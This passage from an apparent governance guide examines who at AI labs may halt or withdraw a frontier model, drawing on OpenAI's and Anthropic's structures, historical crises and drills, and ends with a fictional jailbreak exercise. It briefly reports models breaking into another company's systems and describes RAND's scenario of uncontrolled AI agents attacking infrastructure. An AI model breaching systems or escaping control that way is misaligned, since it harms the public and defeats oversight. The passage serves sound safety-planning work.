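The framework understates the Safety and Security Committee's power to halt a release. The committee belongs to OpenAI's nonprofit, which controls the public benefit corporation that runs the business. When OpenAI restructured in October 2025, it signed an agreement with the California Attorney General (2025) confirming that the committee can require safety measures "up to and including halting the release of models or AI systems", even if OpenAI's own risk thresholds would permit the launch. OpenAI must also give the committee an effective right of approval over the corporation's actions on safety and security. It must warn the attorney general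 before making any material change to the committee's authority, so this power can't be removed as quietly as the promise to hold drills was.

The Delaware Department of Justice's *AG Jennings completes review of OpenAI recapitalization* (2025) lists similar commitments. On safety and security, the corporation's directors may consider only the company's mission, not shareholders' financial interests. The committee's chair, Zico Kolter, does not sit on the corporation's board but may attend its meetings. Apart from him, the nonprofit and the corporation had the same directors at the time. OpenAI had a year to ensure that at least two of the nonprofit's directors, including Kolter, did not also sit on the corporation's board.

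Neither agreement explicitly mentions withdrawing a model after its release. The committee could argue that withdrawal is another safety measure, and that its remit covers deployment as well as development. The company's lawyers could answer that the committee can require nothing beyond halting a release. The committee's reading seems more natural, but OpenAI should settle the question before an emergency.

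Critics also doubted that the nonprofit would use its powers. Robert Weissman, of the campaign group Public Citizen, called its control "illusory", saying there was no evidence that it had ever imposed its values on the business (The Philadelphia Inquirer, 2025). Not for Private Gain, a coalition that had fought the plan, was more positive. Its *Statement on OpenAI's Restructuring* (2025) counted the power to halt a release among the most important improvements.

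OpenAI has since paused one kind of training on its latest models for two weeks, as it announced in *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026). The pause came after its models broke into the systems of another AI company, Hugging Face, and after early tests of a model called Astra. It was the first time OpenAI had paused any development over safety, according to Forlini (2026) in *OpenAI says it paused AI training for two weeks*. In September the company chose not to release GPT-6.1 Astra, CBS News reported in *OpenAI holds off on releasing new model over safety concerns*. These decisions show that OpenAI's leaders will accept delay and expense. They are weak evidence that the committee would overrule those leaders, because its part in the decisions is unclear.

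The February 2025 version of Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework named three internal councils as examples of bodies that might approve the company's response when a model reached a warning threshold. Microsoft's Frontier Governance Framework, published the same month, left the decision to the executives in charge of its AI governance programme or their delegates. It also committed Microsoft to pause development and deployment if it found a risk it could not sufficiently reduce. Neither document named a person who could withdraw a live model at night without anyone else's approval.

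Even a clear list of names and roles goes out of date. In August 2026 the Financial Times reported that in July OpenAI had disbanded its Preparedness team, which assessed catastrophic risks. OpenAI disputed this and said the team still existed (Constantin, 2026, *OpenAI preparedness team*). A lab can check its own list with little effort by phoning everyone on it at the start of a drill.

### Anthropic's shares and a disagreement at the top

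Anthropic's plan to sell shares to the public adds another set of people who might claim a say. Anthropic's *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), filed on 26 October, describes five classes of stock:

- Class A is the stock for public investors. Each share has one vote, but all of them together never have more than 49.9% of the total.
- Class F is a single share that belongs to a company owned by the seven co-founders. It carries 50.1% of the vote on general matters, including the election of any directors whom the trust does not choose.
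- Class T is a single share that belongs to the Long-Term Benefit Trust. It lets the trust elect and remove a majority of the directors.
- Class E is for employees other than the founders, and carries votes only on certain limited matters. A month earlier, Business Standard's *Anthropic seeks 50.1% voting control for co-founders ahead of IPO* (2026) described these as tie-breaking votes on some corporate issues.
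- Class N is mainly for business partners such as Amazon and Google, and has no votes except where the law requires them.

Shareholders don't normally vote on whether to switch off a product. The chief executive runs the company, the board can instruct or replace the chief executive, and the trust can replace most of the board. If the trustees wanted a halt that the board and the chief executive opposed, they would have to replace directors first, which could take days even without a court challenge.

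Suppose they did so and the founders objected. The founders' share carries no vote on the trust's directors, so it could not stop the change alone. But *Anthropic Files Its S-1* (Mowshowitz, 2026), a commentator's close reading of the filing, concludes that the founders and employees together can overrule the trust. If so, the trust could win the first few days of a dispute and lose in the end. Mowshowitz also thinks the trust looks like a good governance body but not an AI safety body. Its four current members are a charity executive, a national security expert, a former chairman of the Federal Reserve and a physicist. In an argument over test results, they would probably depend on Anthropic's staff or outside experts.

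The founders might also disagree. Lichtenberg (2026), in *Anthropic's dual-class share structure borrows ideas from Mark Zuckerberg, Elon Musk*, explains that if most of them cannot agree on how to vote, their votes follow the same split as those of public shareholders. Investors who normally have almost no influence would then settle the matter. The founders' control ends once fewer than three of them have remained in the holding company for 90 days. These rules matter in a long struggle over the company, but they are far too slow for deciding whether to halt a model.

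A tied board is the more immediate problem. *Anthropic's corporate structure* (loops, 2026), a post on the forum LessWrong, reports that the board had seven seats in early October. The trust had the right to fill four, but one of those was vacant, which left three directors chosen by the trust and three chosen by shareholders. The chief executive, Dario Amodei, breaks ties, so he would have had the deciding vote if the board had split evenly over whether to overrule him and withdraw a model. The post describes the rules before the share sale, and Anthropic may change them. Any lab could have the same problem if its chief executive sits on the board that reviews his decisions.

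### OpenAI's board crisis of November 2023

The best-known test of formal authority at an AI lab concerned the power to dismiss a chief executive, not the power to halt a model. In 2023 a majority of the six members of OpenAI's nonprofit board could dismiss its chief executive, Sam Altman. Investors had no vote. Microsoft had committed about $13 billion but had no seat on the board, and OpenAI had warned investors that it would be wise to view their money in the spirit of a donation.

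On Friday 17 November, four directors dismissed Altman and removed OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, as chairman of the board. They announced that Altman had not been consistently candid with them but gave no example. Microsoft learned of the decision minutes before the public did. Brockman resigned the same day.

Investors and senior staff spent the weekend trying to bring Altman back. The directors refused and on Sunday appointed an outsider, Emmett Shear, as interim chief executive. Within hours Microsoft announced that it would hire Altman and Brockman to lead a new research group. By the end of Monday more than 700 of about 770 employees had signed a letter threatening to join them unless the board resigned. Ilya Sutskever, who had voted for the dismissal three days earlier, also signed. Late on Tuesday OpenAI announced an agreement for Altman to return. Only one of the four directors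 who had removed him, Adam D'Angelo, kept his seat.

The directors could dismiss Altman, but they could not make anyone work for his successor. Microsoft's offer made the employees' threat to leave realistic, because they could go together and continue their work elsewhere. The employees also had money at stake, since investors were preparing to buy staff shares at a price that valued the company at about $86 billion. The directors refused to explain themselves, which gave undecided employees no reason to take their side.

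The law firm WilmerHale later reviewed the events. According to OpenAI's March 2024 summary, the firm found that the board had acted within its discretion, but that Altman's conduct did not require his removal. It also found that the directors had moved quickly, without a full inquiry or warning the main people affected, and that concerns about product safety had not caused the decision.

Halting a model would probably meet less resistance than dismissing a chief executive. Employees who would resign over a popular chief executive might accept losing one model for two days, particularly if they had seen the evidence. But directors who can stop a model only by dismissing the person running the company would face the same pressures as OpenAI's board did in 2023. They need a smaller power, such as the right of OpenAI's committee to halt a release. They also need a successor who has agreed to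 serve and an explanation they are willing to give staff on the first day.

### What NASA's managers failed to ask

Unlike OpenAI's directors, who used their authority and lost, NASA's managers left uncontested authority unused during the space shuttle Columbia's last flight. About 82 seconds after launch on 16 January 2003, a piece of insulating foam hit the shuttle's left wing. Engineers who saw the impact on film wanted pictures of the wing in orbit, which the military might have been able to take. Linda Ham chaired the Mission Management Team, the senior group in charge of the flight. She ended a request to the Defense Department after asking who needed the pictures and finding no official requirement for them. The shuttle broke up on its return on 1 February, killing all seven crew.

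The Columbia Accident Investigation Board's report, published that August, found that the team had met only five times during the 16-day mission, although the rules called for daily meetings. It also found that the managers had reversed the usual burden of proof. Engineers normally had to show that a flight was safe, but here they had to show that it was unsafe, which they couldn't do without the pictures. The investigators thought that a rescue by another shuttle would have been difficult but feasible if NASA had discovered the damage early enough.

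One recommendation of the Columbia Accident Investigation Board applies almost directly to AI labs. The board told NASA to train the mission managers themselves, using emergencies that arise after launch, could kill the crew and involve many unknowns. The managers were to work through these cases with engineers and contractors at other sites. The board also recommended an independent technical authority with no responsibility for schedule or cost. In 2005 an outside task group judged that NASA had met the training recommendation, which shows that the managers practised but not that they made better decisions afterwards.

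OpenAI now has a rule that puts the burden of proof on the case for continuing, as the investigators wanted. Its monitoring system checks for signs that a model in training or testing has crossed a critical security boundary, and the most urgent kind of alert pages the safety, security and research teams. If they cannot conclusively show within 30 minutes that the alert is false, OpenAI expects them to pause the activity. An unresolved argument between the teams should therefore end in a pause.

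The rule doesn't cover withdrawing a model from the public, which would cost far more. It also doesn't specify who may restart the work. After the Hugging Face incident, OpenAI considered each research task separately before letting it resume, but it has not named the people who gave permission.

### Do workers use the authority to stop?

Some industries allow any worker to stop a job that seems dangerous, a right known as stop-work authority. Since 2013, US regulations have required offshore oil and gas companies to grant it. Anyone who sees an imminent danger may stop the work, and everyone else must comply at once. Only one designated person at the site may decide that the danger has passed, and that person must record the decision in writing.

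Workers don't always use their right to stop work when they should. The crew of the Deepwater Horizon drilling rig already had that right in April 2010, when a crucial pressure test on the well gave abnormal results. They accepted an innocent explanation and carried on, and eleven people died in the explosion that night. The national commission on the disaster cited a survey, conducted shortly before it, of crews at Transocean, the rig's owner. About 46% of those surveyed believed that some colleagues feared reprisals for reporting unsafe situations. But fear may not have affected the decision that night, since people who believe a test result is harmless have no reason to stop.

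Telling people to speak up may not help much either. In a randomised trial, Raemer and colleagues (2016) gave some experienced anaesthetists a workshop on challenging colleagues, then put all of them through a simulated operation. Those who had attended the workshop were no more likely than the others to object to a colleague's mistake.

Toyota's assembly lines are a more encouraging example, because workers there routinely pull a cord whenever they notice a problem. The first pull only summons a team leader, and the line stops if they can't solve the problem before the car reaches the end of that work area. A pull causes little disruption, and nobody treats it as an accusation. Pausing a single test run of a frontier model could work the same way, though withdrawing the model is very different.

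None of this shows how often people use stop-work authority when they should, because companies rarely record when somebody considers stopping work but keeps quiet. People seem more likely to use it when stopping is routine and causes little disruption, and when nobody has suffered for doing so.

Labs should worry about how staff interpret the treatment of their colleagues. In October 2026, Korbak, Wang and Balesni, three safety researchers whom OpenAI had just dismissed, wrote to its oversight bodies. They warned in the letter, *OpenAI cannot make AI safe on its own*, that their dismissal had made former colleagues afraid to speak. The letter gives one side of a dispute and is not about an attempt to halt a model, but an engineer deciding whether to wake the chief executive at night may well think of it.

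### A model table of decision rights

A lab could adapt the following table. In it, the "safety officer" is a senior executive with no responsibility for launches or revenue, and the "safety committee" is made up of non-executive directors. The time limits are rough judgements, and a lab should change them if its drills show they don't work.

| Decision | Who may take it | Deputy | How long it lasts | If people disagree or don't answer |
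|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pause a training run or test | On-call safety lead, alone | Next person on the rota | 24 hours | The pause goes ahead |
| Restrict or withdraw a live model | Safety officer or chief executive, either one alone | One named deputy for each; the on-call safety lead if none of the four answers within 30 minutes | 48 hours | The halt goes ahead |
| End a halt early | Chief executive and safety officer together | Their deputies, but nobody may sign twice | Not applicable | The halt runs its full time |
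| Extend a halt | Safety committee, by majority | Other non-executive directors, chosen in advance | 7 days, renewable with written reasons | The halt continues for 7 days, once only |
| Settle a second deadlock | Chair of the safety committee, after hearing an outside expert chosen in advance | Another non-executive director | Decision due within 24 hours | The full board meets, and the halt continues until it decides |

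If the safety committee votes against an extension, the halt ends when its time runs out, and the engineers then restore the model. Neither the chief executive nor the safety officer can prevent the restart by withholding a signature. Either can order another halt, but only on new evidence.

The table gives the final decision to a director from outside management because a chief executive should not break a tie about his own judgement. It allows only one automatic extension because otherwise a director could keep the model off indefinitely by missing meetings. A lab can't apply these rules to a halt ordered by the government, as in June 2026, because it would need the government's consent to restart.

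### Should stopping be easier than restarting?

The table makes it easier to stop a model than to restart it, because an unnecessary halt usually does less harm than leaving a dangerous model running. An unnecessary 48-hour halt costs the lab money and disrupts customers, but the lab can restore the model afterwards. If a model helps somebody make a weapon, the harm may be impossible to undo.

Halting a model is worthwhile when p × f × H is greater than C, where p is the probability that the danger is real, H is the harm the model would then do if it stayed online, f is the share of that harm a halt would prevent, and C is the total loss from the halt, including the harm to users who lose the service. If H is 100 times C and a halt would prevent half of the harm, the lab should halt the model whenever the danger is more than 2% likely. At that threshold, 49 out of 50 halts would prove unnecessary.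 If the lab punished people for false alarms, soon nobody would be willing to follow the rule.

The same calculation can also justify leaving a model online. Anthropic defended Fable 5 by arguing that other public models could do the same things. This amounts to claiming that f was close to zero, in which case a halt would have achieved almost nothing, however serious the danger was. C may also be very large if hospitals or emergency services depend on the model.

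False halts become more common as more people gain the right to order them. Bostrom, Douglas and Sandberg analysed this problem in *The Unilateralist's Curse* (2016). When any member of a group can act alone, the person who most overestimates the case for acting tends to decide for everyone. Suppose that ten people can each withdraw a model, and that each has an independent 5% chance of doing so wrongly in a given scare. The chance that at least one of them will is about 40%, compared with just under 10% for two people. The table therefore allows a wide group to pause a test, which causes little disruption, but normally only two people and their deputies to withdraw a live model.

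Someone could also abuse the right to stop a model. An attacker might forge evidence of a jailbreak to push users onto a weaker fallback model, and a rival might exaggerate a real jailbreak. An employee might act on a grudge or try to profit from a fall in the share price. Short time limits on halts reduce what such people could gain. It also helps to check the identity of whoever gives the order, record the reasons, and require the committee's approval for a second halt on the same evidence. These objections are good reasons not to let one person stop a model indefinitely, but they seem much weaker against a halt that expires in two days.

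### Testing decision rights in a drill

The simplest test takes five minutes. Before the scenario begins, the organiser asks each participant to write down, without conferring, who could withdraw the model at that moment and who could reverse the decision. If the answers differ, the lab has already found a problem.

The organiser can then remove the chief executive for an hour to see whether a deputy will act. The test is harder if the deputy withdraws the model and the chief executive then returns and orders the engineers to restore it. Under the table above, the engineers should refuse until the safety officer agrees. Engineers who have never practised refusing may well obey, and it is better to find this out in a drill.

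The organiser can split the board by giving directors different evidence. Half of them might receive a worrying report from the safety team, while the others hear from an outside expert who considers the tests flawed. An empty seat makes a tie more likely, and is realistic given Anthropic's own vacancy. The organiser then moves the clock forward to the end of the 48 hours and asks whether the model is on or off. The directors should be able to answer from the written rules without arguing about what would be best.

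A second round can add the pressures of November 2023. Hundreds of employees sign a letter against the halt, a big investor threatens to sue, and a competitor offers jobs to the whole research team. The directors must write a short explanation of their decision, and a group of real employees reads it and decides whether to support them. These employees can't fully reproduce a revolt because their savings aren't at stake in the exercise, but they can tell the directors whether the explanation is convincing.

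At least one drill should involve a false alarm. The safety officer halts the model on reasonable evidence, and the danger turns out not to exist. The organiser watches how the other executives treat the safety officer, and later gives the officer another ambiguous warning to see whether they hesitate. The real executives and directors need to take part in these drills, as NASA's investigators recommended for its managers, because a drill with substitutes would not show the lab how its actual decision-makers behave.

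## Choosing the type of drill and writing the scenario

Once a lab has decided who may halt a model, it needs a realistic scenario for practising the halt. The organiser must first choose between a tabletop exercise, a functional exercise and a wargame.

The choice of drill depends mainly on what the lab doubts about its plan. A tabletop is enough to test its leaders' judgement, but testing how fast its staff can act takes a functional exercise. A wargame is worth the extra trouble when the danger comes from someone who will react to the lab's actions, such as an attacker who moves to new accounts after the lab blocks the old ones.

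### What each type costs

Organisers rarely publish what their drills cost, but the time people spend on them gives a rough idea. *Infinite Potential*, by Smith, Boudreaux and colleagues (2025) at RAND, an American policy research organisation, describes a tabletop that ten to 16 people can play in two hours without preparing. Functional exercises need much more notice. PJM (2025), which runs the electricity grid in part of the eastern United States, asked companies joining a two-day November drill to choose their level of participation and write one to three injects by the end of June. Wargames vary most in size. The U.S. Air Force's *USAF GE 26 showcases new AI-enabled WarMatrix wargaming capability* (2026) describes a two-week game with more than 150 participants.

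If an hour of a participant's time costs $300, a two-hour tabletop for 16 people costs about $10,000, a two-day functional exercise for 100 staff costs about $480,000, and a two-week wargame for 150 people costs $3.6 million. These figures leave out preparation, which for a tabletop may cost more than the event. Even so, a lab whose model earns $20 million a day takes in the cost of the wargame in less than five hours. Executives' time is probably harder to get than the money, especially in the weeks before a launch.

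The ranges in this table are rough judgements for a single lab.

| Drill | Choose it to find out whether | People | Time to play | Time to prepare |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tabletop exercise | Leaders agree on who decides and on what evidence | 8 to 16 | 2 to 4 hours | 2 to 4 weeks |
| Functional exercise | Staff can carry out the plan in time | 30 to 100 | 1 to 2 days | 3 to 6 months |
| Wargame | The plan survives an opponent who adapts | 15 to 150, including the opposing team and umpires | 1 day to 2 weeks | 2 to 12 months |

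A lab that has never held a drill should start with a tabletop exercise. Timing 100 people as they carry out a plan is of little use if the plan doesn't name anyone who can order the halt.

### How GridEx combines two types

GridEx, an event for North American electricity companies, combines a functional exercise with a tabletop. The North American Electric Reliability Corporation (NERC), which sets reliability standards for the grid, has held it every two years since 2011. The latest edition, GridEx VIII, took place on 18 and 19 November 2025. More than 370 organisations took part, 48% more than in 2023 (American Public Power Association, 2025). On 20 November, executives from industry and government held a separate, invitation-only tabletop.

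During the first two days, staff play from their normal workplaces. A control team near Washington sends them injects, and they follow their own procedures and respond with simulated calls and messages, according to SANS's *GridEx VIII 2025* (2025). The 2025 scenario was a coordinated attack by a hostile state. The organisers deliberately make the attack very hard to handle. "We actually do try to break the grid," Manny Cancel, who then ran the NERC centre behind the exercise, told ASIS International (2024). He wanted utilities to face awkward questions about how they would communicate and how their response would have to change. A lab could make its own drill similarly hard by having its first countermeasure fail.

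The executives then discuss the strategic and policy problems that the exercise raised. This spares them two days of operational detail and lets them work on problems their own staff have just faced. But a lab can't copy this arrangement exactly, because its engineers can't begin withdrawing a model until the executives order it. The executives need to be available during the functional exercise to give or refuse that order. They can leave wider questions, such as what the company should tell regulators about its risk thresholds, for the next day.

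GridEx VIII also exposed a legal problem. In one scenario, drones targeted a switchyard at a nuclear power station. Utilities can detect nearby drones, but they are reluctant to act against one in flight because US aviation rules treat it like any other aircraft. NERC's spokeswoman told Utility Dive that utilities can deal with a drone only once it is safely on the ground, "which is often too late". NERC asked the US and Canadian governments to clarify what utilities may do. A lab's drill might expose a similar problem if an engineer wants to read a customer's private conversations to see whether a jailbreak has spread, and nobody knows whether the contract allows it.

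NERC released its report on the lessons of the exercise in March 2026 and plans improvements for the next exercise in 2027 (American Public Power Association, 2026). The growth in attendance suggests that utilities find GridEx useful, but it isn't evidence that they would handle a real attack better. Some also have a regulatory reason to attend. Graham (2025) points out in *GridEx VIII* that the exercise can help companies meet standards that require them to test their incident plans, in some cases at least every 15 months.

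Graham, head of security at a power cooperative, also describes two cheaper options that NERC introduced in 2025. "GridEx-in-a-Box" contains two short scenarios, one physical and one cyber, with ready-made injects that a small company can choose from. The other is a set of slides with notes for the discussion leader. Participation by small and medium-sized utilities rose 70% that year. An AI industry body could write something similar for smaller labs, which may have no one with time to write a scenario.

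### Whether players may break the script

The attack in GridEx follows a script, which is fine for practising a response. A wargame lets the opponents choose their own moves, and they may end the game on the first morning. The US military had this problem in Millennium Challenge 2002, an exercise that involved 13,500 service members and cost $250 million.

*Millennium Challenge* (Zenko, 2015) reconstructs the exercise from the official report and interviews with most of the senior officials. The exercise was meant to test new ideas for fighting fast, high-technology wars. A "blue" team of 350 people played the American forces. A "red" team of 90, under a retired Marine general named Paul Van Riper, played a hostile state in the Persian Gulf. General Buck Kernan, whose command ran the exercise, promised "free play" and said the red team could win.

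The blue team opened with an ultimatum that included a demand for surrender. Van Riper expected an attack to follow, so he struck first. He fired missiles from land, from commercial ships and from low-flying aircraft, and sent speedboats full of explosives at the fleet. The attack overwhelmed the fleet's defences and sank 19 ships, including the aircraft carrier. Van Riper recalled that it took five or perhaps ten minutes.

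Kernan had real troops waiting to practise an assault, and only 36 hours for them to do it. The assault could not go ahead without a fleet, so he told the controllers to refloat the ships. The controllers later forbade the red team to fire on the blue team's transport aircraft, and ordered it to leave its air defences in the open, where the blue team could easily destroy them. Van Riper gave up command six days into the exercise and spent the rest of it as an adviser. The blue team achieved most of its objectives.

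Van Riper set out his complaints in a secret memo, *Opposition Force Senior Mentor's Observations of Millennium Challenge 2002* (2002). The National Security Archive (2024) announced the memo's release more than a decade after Nate Jones, then on its staff, requested it. According to the memo, the controllers counted only four ships as destroyed because they had worked out how many ships the blue team needed to carry on. A naval expert found that the simulation had wrongly stopped the blue team from shooting down some of the missiles, but correcting the error would have saved only one ship.

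Some of the restrictions in the memo were unrelated to the sinking. The red team could not start major attacks at night because the blue team did not have enough staff to play around the clock. The controllers also limited Van Riper's efforts to confuse the blue team about who was in charge of his country, because the officials who would have had to respond were busy with their regular jobs. The simulated news channel hardly questioned anything the blue team did. A lab could easily make its own drill too comfortable in the same ways, by stopping play at 6 pm, excusing a busy lawyer or inventing a friendly reporter.

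Officials denied rigging the exercise. Kernan said that it had not been about winning or losing, and that he regretted using the words "free play". Others insisted that the exercise had validated every major concept. But in its own 752-page report, published years later, the command conceded that the controllers had constrained the red team to the point "where the end state was scripted".

Refloating the ships was reasonable. The troops needed the practice, and according to OODA Loop, which puts the fleet at 16 ships, Van Riper had expected the controllers to reset the game. He had a much stronger complaint about what happened next, when the controllers made sure that the blue team would win and officials then treated the win as evidence that their ideas worked. Zenko says that Van Riper already distrusted those ideas and set out to discredit them. Yet the blue commander, General B. B. Bell,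 thought that Van Riper had done exactly what he was supposed to do, and went on to set up at least 20 red teams.

A lab may need to reset its drill too. If the opposing team steals the model's weights at 9:30 am, the executives may have little left to decide. The organiser should write down what happened and how, let the players discuss it, and announce the changes before restarting. Everything after the reset is still useful practice, but the lab shouldn't cite it as evidence that its plan works. It also helps to give the opposing team its limits in writing beforehand, and to let its leader write part of the final report without the executives editing it.

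### Proud Prophet

In June 1983 the US military let a nuclear wargame called Proud Prophet run to a disastrous end. It used real American war plans, and the economist Thomas Schelling helped design it. The defence secretary, Caspar Weinberger, and the chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff, General John Vessey, secretly took part, so it included some of the people who would have made the decisions in a real war.

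The political scientist Paul Bracken described the outcome in *The Second Nuclear Age* (2012). The American side tried limited nuclear strikes, hoping the Soviet side would see the danger and back down. The Soviet players saw only an attack and retaliated. The fighting grew into an all-out nuclear war that killed about half a billion people in its first exchanges. Bracken wrote that American leaders afterwards dropped several strategies that had looked plausible on paper, including limited nuclear war.

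It is hard to check how much the game changed policy, because many of the records were secret and other events in 1983 also alarmed American leaders. The game also could not show what Moscow would have done, since Americans played the Soviet side. But the players could learn that their strategy relied on the enemy reading a limited strike as they intended. A lab that restricts a model instead of withdrawing it may be making a similar assumption. It may see the restriction as a careful first step, while officials see a refusal to act and attackers conclude that they have a few days and must hurry.

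### What a wargame can show

Wargaming researchers mostly agree that games are good at revealing options and hidden assumptions but poor at predicting what will happen. Schelling argued that nobody, however imaginative, can list the things that would never occur to them. An opponent can think of some of them. In *The Art of Wargaming* (1990), Peter Perla treated games as a way to study how people make decisions rather than to calculate who would win. Robert Rubel of the Naval War College warned in 2006 that a flaw in a game's design can also teach players a convincing but false lesson.

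The result of a single game depends heavily on its players, so researchers can learn more by repeating it. Schneider, Schechter and Shaffer (2023) ran the same nuclear crisis game with more than 500 players. They varied whether each team could hack the enemy's nuclear command system and whether its own was vulnerable, so that they could compare the teams' choices as in an experiment. A lab can't repeat a drill in this way, because it has only one chief executive, who can be new to a given scenario only once. If the executives leave a dangerous model online during a drill, the lab learns that this could happen and perhaps why, but not how often it would.

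Players also know that nobody will be hurt and no money is at stake, so they may halt a model more readily in a game than in reality. This is a good reason to distrust a drill in which everyone quickly agrees to stop.

### RAND's Day After AGI exercises

RAND has used a series of short exercises, called Day After AGI, to explore crises caused by advanced AI. AGI stands for artificial general intelligence, a loosely defined term for AI that can do any intellectual task a person can. In the version that Smith and colleagues describe, the players act as senior US officials who must advise the president. A facilitator leads the discussion and an expert briefs the players on the crisis. Nobody plays the attacker, so this is a tabletop exercise rather than a wargame.

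The story has two turns. In the first, a huge cyberattack hits vehicles, robots, and water and power systems, and kills 26 people in Los Angeles. The players don't know who is responsible. In the second, a week later, they learn that AI agents outside anyone's control carried out the attack and are spreading around the world. The players decide what to do next and look back at their earlier advice.

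RAND ran this scenario four times over two months in 2025, with 50 players in all. One group consisted entirely of current and former government officials, while another had nine junior analysts among its 12 members and nobody who had served at the top of government.

In every run, the players' advice depended on who they thought was behind the attack. If it was China, they wanted to deter further aggression, perhaps by moving forces towards Taiwan. If it was a runaway AI, they wanted China's help to contain it. They could not easily do both, so some players looked for steps that would make sense in either case, such as strengthening the defences of critical systems and isolating data centres that attackers might have compromised.

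The players also wanted to shut down vulnerable systems but did not know whether the government could do it, which systems to choose, or what else would stop working. They asked for a plan made in advance and for a way to coordinate with the companies involved. Some wanted help from AI labs, because most of the people who could analyse a rogue model work there.

These findings are modest evidence because they record what 50 people said they would want in a scenario that guided them towards shutdowns, and RAND had not yet tested whether any of the proposed plans would help. RAND also changed the scenario slightly between runs. The design is still worth copying because two hours is short enough to repeat the exercise with several groups, and the second turn makes players reconsider a decision they have already defended. A lab could run the same scenario first with deputies and then with executives,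 and ask why their answers differed.

### When a halt is worth its cost

The players in a lab's drill will need a way to argue about whether the evidence is strong enough to halt the model. They can use a simpler form of the previous section's calculation, which combines the earlier p and f into a single p, the chance that the halt prevents the harm. The lab should halt the model when p × H is greater than C, the cost of halting.

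A fictional lab called Larkfield earns $20 million a day from its model, Lark, so a three-day halt would cost it $60 million. If the possible harm is $5 billion, the break-even value of p is $60 million divided by $5 billion, or 1.2%. Larkfield should halt Lark only if p is higher than that.

Now suppose Larkfield receives twenty such warnings a year, each with a 1% chance of being true, and a halt would prevent all the harm from a true one. Halting every time costs 20 × $60 million, or $1.2 billion. It prevents an expected 20 × 1% × $5 billion, or $1 billion, of harm. Larkfield therefore loses $200 million a year on average, and Lark is offline for 60 days a year. In about four years out of five, all twenty warnings would be false.

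Larkfield could reduce the cost of halts without ignoring the warnings. If it cut each halt to two days, the yearly cost would fall to $800 million, less than the harm averted. A quick test that ruled out half of the false warnings without missing a true one would help even more. Larkfield would then halt Lark about ten times a year, at a cost of roughly $600 million, and still avert the full $1 billion in harm. But a test that takes two days saves little if the model stays offline while it runs, so it is worth timing the lab's first tests in a drill.

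The sums leave out a lot. Larkfield loses revenue when it halts the model, but other people suffer most of the harm if it doesn't, so a lab that counts only its own losses will halt too rarely. Revenue is also a poor measure of how much a halt harms customers. Some will do their work a few days later, while a hospital may lose far more than it pays for the model. US regulators often value preventing one death at about $13 million, which makes $5 billion equivalent to about 380 deaths. Few people would accept a company risking those deaths because the expected revenue was slightly larger. Larkfield might reasonably pay the extra $200 million a year as insurance against a disaster it could never undo.

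The value of p will usually be the hardest thing to agree on. Labs have very little experience of how often warnings of this kind prove true. The people estimating p also have different interests, since a safety researcher may fear blame for a disaster and a sales director may fear missing a target. Even if they agree that the danger is real, they may disagree about whether a halt would prevent it, because attackers might already have what they need.

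If Larkfield's safety officer puts p at 5%, the expected benefit of a halt is $250 million. If the head of product puts it at 0.2%, the expected benefit is $10 million. The rule narrows their disagreement to whether p is above or below 1.2%, though it can't settle who is right. The organiser should have each player write down an estimate of p before anyone speaks, and then ask what evidence would move that estimate to the other side of 1.2%.

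### A one-day scenario for Larkfield

This scenario is a functional exercise with a small element of free play. Executives and staff work from their usual places, and nobody touches the live model. Four controllers play everyone outside the company. Two security researchers play the attackers and may make one move of their own choosing. Larkfield follows the decision rights in the previous section's table, so either the chief executive or the safety officer, acting alone, can withdraw Lark for up to 48 hours.

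Before the drill, the organiser writes down whether ordinary users can make the jailbreak work and seals the note. Every inject should be compatible with either answer. The controllers consult the note only to keep their replies consistent.

The story begins on a Thursday.

- 9:00 am: ambiguous evidence. An outside researcher emails the on-call safety lead a conversation in which Lark gives instructions for disabling pumps at a water-treatment plant. Larkfield's testers get similar answers in three of 20 attempts. One in-house expert thinks the instructions would work on older equipment. Another finds two mistakes in them and says the rest is in public manuals. The organiser sends the first opinion only to the safety officer's deputy, and the second only to the head of product.
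- 9:30 am: an absent executive. The safety officer is in surgery and will not be available that day. The deputy has the same power to withdraw Lark, but the chief executive joins the call and wants another day of tests.
- 10:30 am: a leak. A reporter reads the press officer an internal message in which an engineer wrote that Larkfield should have pulled Lark the night before. The story will run in 45 minutes.
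- 11:15 am: publication. The article includes a screenshot that shows half of the researcher's prompt. Over the next 20 minutes, the number of accounts trying something similar rises from 40 to 600.
- 11:45 am: first decision. The players must withdraw Lark, restrict it or leave it alone. Each of them privately writes down an estimate of p, and whoever decides records the reasons in two sentences.
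- 1:00 pm: a large customer's plea. An ambulance service uses Lark to translate emergency calls. If Lark is offline, the service reports that the fallback model is getting addresses wrong, and asks for Lark back within the hour. If Lark is still running, the service has read the article and wants a written promise that it will stay on all weekend. Otherwise the service must call in human interpreters by 2:00 pm.
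- 1:45 pm: the attackers' move. The two researchers choose what to do. If Larkfield has kept Lark running for trusted customers, for instance, they may try to take over one of those customers' accounts.
- 2:30 pm: a jump in time. The clock moves to 8:45 am on Saturday. If the players withdrew Lark at 11:45 am on Thursday, three hours of the halt remain. The safety officer is back.
- 2:40 pm: a late fact. Engineers discover that the outside researcher had a special testing account with weaker filters. Larkfield's three successful attempts came from accounts of the same kind. The engineers have since tried the technique 200 times on ordinary accounts, and it has failed every time.
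- 3:30 pm: final decision. If Lark is offline, the players can restore it at once, let the halt run out, or ask the safety committee to extend it. If it is running, they decide whether to close the case.
- 4:00 pm: end of play. Everyone writes down a new estimate of p and what changed their mind, before any discussion.

The leak tests more than the press office. The article could increase the danger as well as the embarrassment, because attackers may be able to rebuild the whole prompt from half of it. Players who spend the 45 minutes only on a statement will probably miss this. The safety officer's absence creates a different difficulty, because the deputy has to use the officer's authority in front of a chief executive who wants to wait.

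The late fact suggests a false alarm but doesn't prove there was one. If the technique worked once in every 500 attempts on ordinary accounts, 200 tests would still find nothing about two-thirds of the time, and an attacker could try thousands of times. Letting the halt run for its last three hours would now cost Larkfield only $2.5 million. A seven-day extension would cost $140 million, which is justified only if p is at least 2.8%, assuming the harm is still $5 billion. The players could sensibly let the halt run out while the engineers keep testing, and then restore Lark unless the tests find something new.

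Players will think of responses that aren't in the script, such as blocking every question about industrial equipment. The controllers should allow such a response if an engineer can explain how to do it and how long it would take. They shouldn't steer the players back towards a full withdrawal just because they have prepared more injects for it.

The organiser should change the ending if Larkfield plays the scenario again. Players will learn to stop the model as soon as the first email arrives if every drill ends with a real disaster, or to wait if every drill ends with a false alarm.

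## Switching the model off and bringing it back

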